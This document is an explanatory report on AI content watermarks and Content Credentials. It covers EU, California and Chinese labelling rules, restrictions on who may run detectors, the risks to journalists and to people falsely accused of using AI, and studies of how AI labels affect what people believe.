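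Certification could also harm people who don't have it. Someone who films police violence on an old phone may have no way to sign the video. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University, told the Post of a possible "dystopia" in which people mistrust every photograph and video until someone authenticates it. C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system, but its explainer gives an answer beginning with "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

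A newsroom that knows its photographers will probably find certification more useful than the marks that AI companies add, because it can require signed originals and question anyone who does not supply them. A social platform receives files from strangers and can't expect most of them to own a signing camera, so it has more to gain from reading those marks.

### Adoption by late 2026

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials. Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II and Google's Pixel 10 phone now also support them. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that issues certificates for the R1 and R5 Mark II, adds trusted time stamps and checks a picture's history. Apple could bring signing to far more people, but gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026),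 a summary of an October PetaPixel article, still discusses built-in signing on the iPhone as a possibility.

OpenAI announced in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* that it had joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024. In their September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues found both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks in output from OpenAI and Google. Meta also sits on the committee, but the picture the researchers made with its AI tool had only unsigned metadata.

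Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to supported files that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPEG images, and offers a free tool for checking them. As with the text watermark, the record shows only that Claude processed the file, so a genuine picture that Claude converted to another format may carry this record too.

### Risks to journalists and their sources

Records that help a newspaper prove where a picture came from can also expose the person who took it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a report on this danger by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that generally supports transparency rules for AI. In the report's main example, a documentary filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs a production program. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later films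 managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. When she sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, the file still contains her name.

WITNESS also warns that, without any change to the standard, a government could make journalists register their identity before they can publish with valid records. Even if the records leave out the name, someone who collected the times, places and device numbers from months of an activist's photographs could work out where the activist goes. Viewers face a risk too, because checking a file can leave a trace of who looked at it.

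The standard has some privacy safeguards. Adding Content Credentials is optional. The core specification does not deal with people's identities, though a separate extension, *Identity Assertion*, lets someone link a named person to a file. Software can also delete a statement from a record and leave the rest checkable, because the claim holds a separate hash for each statement. C2PA's explainer gives the example of a human rights organisation that removes a witness's details from footage of police violence before using it as evidence.

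These options protect people who know they exist. The filmmaker could have turned off the identity setting, but it was in an advanced panel she had never opened. Deleting her name later would not have changed the copy she had already sent. A program that left names out by default would have protected her even if she knew nothing about the standard.

Some of the privacy protections also weaken security. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional out of concern for privacy. A validator that asks a certificate authority about one certificate may reveal which files someone is looking at. However, that check would have caught the pug image. The hash also doesn't cover a picture's location, so photographers can delete the location without breaking the signature, but an attacker can also insert a false one.

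Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA could avoid both compromises. A validator could download a complete list of revoked certificates without revealing which certificate it was checking, but the standard currently forbids this. The hash could also cover the location, with an additional signature to confirm any deletion.

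## Who can check a mark and what people conclude from it

Anyone can download a validator and read a Content Credential. Reading a watermark requires a detector, and the company that added the mark usually decides who may run it. Someone who receives a watermarked letter can therefore learn from the mark only if they can run the detector or ask someone who can.

### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The mark can be invisible to people. The duty does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing or leaves the material and its meaning largely unchanged.

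Deployers must disclose deepfakes. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) says the main question is whether the content would falsely appear authentic. A cloned voice of a politician would usually count, while a video of a talking animal would not. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

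A tax notice to one household is probably not a publication of that kind, so the translation office would not have to label it. A machine-translated guide to a new tax law on the region's website probably would need a label, unless an official had reviewed it and the office took responsibility for it. The supplier has to mark the model's output in both cases. If the office builds its own service from a downloaded model, it may count as the provider and have to add the mark itself.

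These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a provider with revenue of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

The Act doesn't specify how to mark anything. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice for that, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. By the end of July, the Commission and a board of national representatives had confirmed that following it is an adequate way to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The law firm Freshfields sets out the Code's main requirements for providers in Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026):

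- Most content needs at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark.
- Free-form text needs only a watermark, because it cannot carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark.
- The provider must offer a way to detect its marks, in principle free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if detection is expensive to run.
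- Different providers' watermark detectors must work together by 2 February 2027.

Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended the 200-token threshold by saying that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). But the tests by Nemecek and colleagues suggest that a text just over the threshold may still be too short for reliable detection.

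About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The European Commission counted 266 by 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok, ElevenLabs or DeepSeek. A company can legally stay out and still mark its output, as ElevenLabs does with SynthID. But it has to convince national authorities that its own measures are adequate, while a signatory can point to the Code.

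### Who can run a detector

For the three largest developers, access depends mainly on the type of content.

| Company | Who can check text | Who can check other content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Organisations that apply and qualify | Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credentials |
| Google | Its public check in Gemini does not accept pasted text | Anyone can check images, video and audio |
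| OpenAI | Researchers and expert organisations that apply and qualify | Anyone can check images, audio and PDFs |

Anthropic lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups as eligible to use its text detector. Some companies that must check their own Claude output can also use it. The information here about Google's text check comes from Vappingo, a proofreading business. OpenAI's public tool checks for Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks.

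OpenAI released its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It adds the mark by default to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API customers anywhere can switch it on. A letter written with ChatGPT outside the EU may therefore carry no mark, even if someone later sends it to a European office. By contrast, Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

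The textGrain detector reports only whether it finds OpenAI's mark and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation. Rijo (2026) writes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, on psychology texts and with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse on mathematics.

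樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports a test on 400-token passages in which replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms lowered the watermark's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter lowered it to 17%. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, also warned that settings tuned on English do not carry over directly to Chinese. A translation office should therefore ask for detection rates in each of its languages.

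Someone checking an anonymous letter for a watermark must also know which company to ask. Mistral published another text watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December, the day the grace period ended. Its detector found 91 to 95% of marked texts with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but it looks for Mistral's mark, not those of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

The Code's February deadline is meant to solve this problem. Companies can query one another's detectors through a standard interface, put a readable signpost in the content to name the right detector, run a shared detector, or propose something equally effective.

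Searching for many marks at once produces more false alarms, because each detector adds its own. If four detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). Twenty detectors would flag about 18%. A shared service would have to either set a stricter threshold for each mark, and so miss more marked text, or tell users the error rate for the whole search.

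Public detectors for images and sound also have problems. After the rules took effect in August, Indicator and WITNESS examined thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Midjourney. Seven did not appear to offer a dedicated public detector. Among the others, only one company's detector recognised every test image made by that company's own AI tool. The task was easier than a real investigation because the testers knew which tool had made each image.

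### Should everyone have access?

OpenAI is keeping its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The argument for this restriction is roughly as follows:

1. Text detectors make errors that vary with length, subject and editing.
2. Many people would treat a result as proof that someone did or did not use AI.
3. Limiting access to specialists should therefore prevent some false accusations and some false reassurance.

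Another reason to restrict access to detectors is that they help attackers remove marks. According to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the Code reserves less reliable methods, such as detecting watermarks in free-form text, for specialists.

Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. Ball (2026) calls the arrangement "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. In Ball's example, someone receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark, although the provider has fully complied with the law.

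Deployers must put a visible label on deepfakes, which partly addresses Ball's point, but a person who wants to deceive the group will not add one. The app that carries the image could read the mark and show a label. Garina explains that platforms that only host or pass on other people's content generally do not count as deployers under the AI Act, although the largest have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

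The argument for restricting detectors is weakest when an organisation with access accuses someone without it. A university could qualify for Anthropic's detector as an educational organisation and use it on a student's essay. The student could not run the detector on an earlier draft, or on an essay written by hand, to see how easily it errs. The Code partly remedies this by allowing detectors to export signed results with a time stamp and a hash of the text. The university could be required to give the student that file and let an independent specialist repeat the test, while the detector stayed closed to the general public.

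### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from providers with more than a million monthly users. These providers must offer a free public detector, put a hidden disclosure in what their systems make, and give users the option of a visible one. The seven companies that Indicator found had no detector therefore face a more immediate problem under California's law than under the EU's, which gave existing systems until December to comply.

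China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must record the origin of AI-generated content in its metadata and add visible or audible labels where the public might otherwise be misled. Platforms must also check uploads. They label a post as AI-generated if the metadata shows that AI made it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform only finds traces of AI.

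| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the marking rule cover text? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who must show the viewer a label? | Deployers, for deepfakes and some published text | Nobody, but providers must offer the option | Providers in many cases, and platforms |
| What can members of the public check themselves? | Most images, audio and video, but text only in limited cases | Images, audio and video from large providers | The visible label |

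The Chinese rules come closest to meeting Ball's objection, because people don't need a detector to learn what the platform found. They also make the platform's mistakes public. A photographer whose genuine picture is labeled "suspected" has to persuade the platform to remove the label. An error by a detector that only researchers can use would do less public damage.

### What labels do to belief

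The EU has three optional icons: one for content that AI generated entirely, one for content that it modified, and a basic one that leads to further information. The Commission had them tested on users in several member states, and Freshfields reports that people noticed and understood the icons significantly better when they included a word such as "modified". That is a good reason to include the word, but the result doesn't show what people believe once they understand the label.

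Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain and varied which ones were labelled "AI-generated". The label lowered people's ratings of the headlines' accuracy and their willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or humans had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large.

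Participants seemed to assume that AI had written a labelled article entirely and without supervision. A newspaper that used AI only to shorten a reporter's headline could therefore lose some of its readers' trust even if the story was accurate. Explaining what the AI did might reduce that loss. An early draft of the EU Code would have required deployers to distinguish "AI-assisted" from "fully AI-generated" content, but the final version dropped this requirement and left the separate icons optional.

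Labels have a more useful effect on misleading images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it might mislead. All of them reduced belief in the claim the image supported. But labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

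According to Uuk, Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli has pointed to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know content is AI-generated. Both findings may be right, since people do not always do what they say they would in a survey, and sharing a post differs from watching a video to the end. A platform could test this on its own users by showing the label to a random half of them and comparing what the two halves share.

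Labels may make no measurable difference to how people respond to political arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much people's opinions moved, how accurate they judged the message to be, or whether they would share it.

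The result may differ from the one for headlines because readers can weigh an argument without trusting its author, but have to take somebody's word for a fact in a headline. If so, a disclosure label is a poor defence against persuasive AI text, even when every company marks its output and every platform shows the label.

### Does a missing label make content look genuine?

Labeling some content can also affect how people respond to unlabeled content. The best-known evidence comes from warnings about false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels. A second saw warnings on some of the false headlines. A third saw those warnings and also labels confirming some of the true headlines.

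| What people saw | False headlines with a warning that they would share | False headlines without a warning that they would share |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | None shown | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, and confirmation of some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The warnings worked on the headlines that carried them, but made people more willing to share false headlines that had no warning. A reader who knows that somebody is checking stories can reasonably treat a missing warning as a weak sign that a story passed. When some true headlines were labeled as confirmed, a missing label no longer suggested that anybody had checked the story, and the increase in sharing disappeared.

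The same could happen with AI labels, since platforms failed to label 39% of the AI-made uploads in the September audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. A viewer who has learned to expect a label might take the unlabelled ones for real photographs. But the size of this effect for AI labels is uncertain, because this experiment used warnings that a story was false, which is a different message from "AI-generated". The third group's results also give some support to certifying genuine photographs as well as marking AI-made ones, because viewers would see that most pictures have not been checked.

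### People accused of using AI

Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology site Techdirt, expects marks to hurt mainly people who use AI openly and sensibly. The argument in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) has three steps:

1. A watermark reduces many different uses of AI to the question of whether someone used it at all.
2. Many people are hostile to any use of AI.
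3. They will use detectors to accuse writers who only had AI help with their own work.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press office whose staff write a release and ask Claude to clean up or translate it. The finished document could carry Claude's mark.

Anthropic replies that proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a mark. The law also exempts that kind of help. The Next Web (2026) notes that the Commission gives grammar correction as its example of exempt editing.

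This reply does not cover translation. A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English would submit a fully watermarked text. A colleague who writes English well would have no watermark to explain, so the burden of explaining one falls more heavily on people working in a second language.

A more accurate detector would not help the researcher, because Claude did choose the words. The mistake would be to conclude that the researcher had cheated. A journal can avoid this mistake by stating in advance which uses of AI it allows and by asking for the Portuguese draft before drawing any conclusion.

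Detectors can also be wrong, so the choice of threshold matters. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors that judge style. They propose that an institution first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. Only Pangram detected AI text accurately within a limit of 0.5%. On their texts, it almost never flagged human writing or missed AI writing, a much better result than early style detectors achieved.

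Even so, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays at the 0.5% limit could accuse up to 50 innocent students, or about 100 at textGrain's target rate of 1%. Some institutions have decided against taking the risk. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes American universities turning away from such tools even though chatbots have made cheating easier. They then need other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student about the essay.

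### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

A person caught on video can claim AI made the video. In August 2024, Donald Trump said a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated, although reporters and thousands of other people had been there. Researchers call the benefit of such a claim the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) used five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to measure whether politicians regain support by falsely denying real scandals. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's statement dismissing the report as misinformation. The false denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but it generally did not help when they had seen a video of it.

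This fits Masnick's observation that people who claim real recordings of themselves are deepfakes usually fail to convince others. But the experiments were done before anyone could make a convincing video with a phone app, and viewers who have since seen many good fakes may find the denial easier to believe.

Marks on AI content are of limited help to a politician's critics. If a detector finds no watermark in the video, the politician can still claim it is AI-generated and say that someone removed the watermark or used an open model. A false detection would seriously damage the critics' case, because the politician could cite it. The five disputed labels that Full Fact reported show how such an argument might begin. A signed record from the camera would be better evidence. If there isn't one, other witnesses or a second recording of the event can be used instead.

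### When a mark has had consequences

The clearest case of a mark leading to a correction is the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell that Snopes exposed. The conditions were favourable, because the mark had survived reposting, the detector was open to fact-checkers, and Snopes had an audience. If the hoax had been a written statement, Snopes would have had to apply for access to a text detector and guess which company's model to check for.

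Google updated its image detector after Full Fact's report in response to criticism, not enforcement. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how the law will work, since the grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December and national authorities need time to investigate. Garina points out that national authorities also lack common tests of whether a mark is good enough, so companies largely rely on their own tests for now. Indicator's audit is one model for an independent test. A regulator could make a picture with each company's tool, submit it to that company's detector, and require a repair if the detector failed.

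Under the Code, deployers should give people a way to report mistakes in visible labels and should correct those mistakes quickly. The Code has no comparable provision for someone whom a third party accuses because of a hidden watermark. The translation office can address that gap in its contracts with agencies it pays for human translation. A contract can state that, after a positive result, the agency sees the detector's report and error rate, has two weeks to produce its drafts, and loses its fee only if an independent reviewer finds that it broke the agreement.
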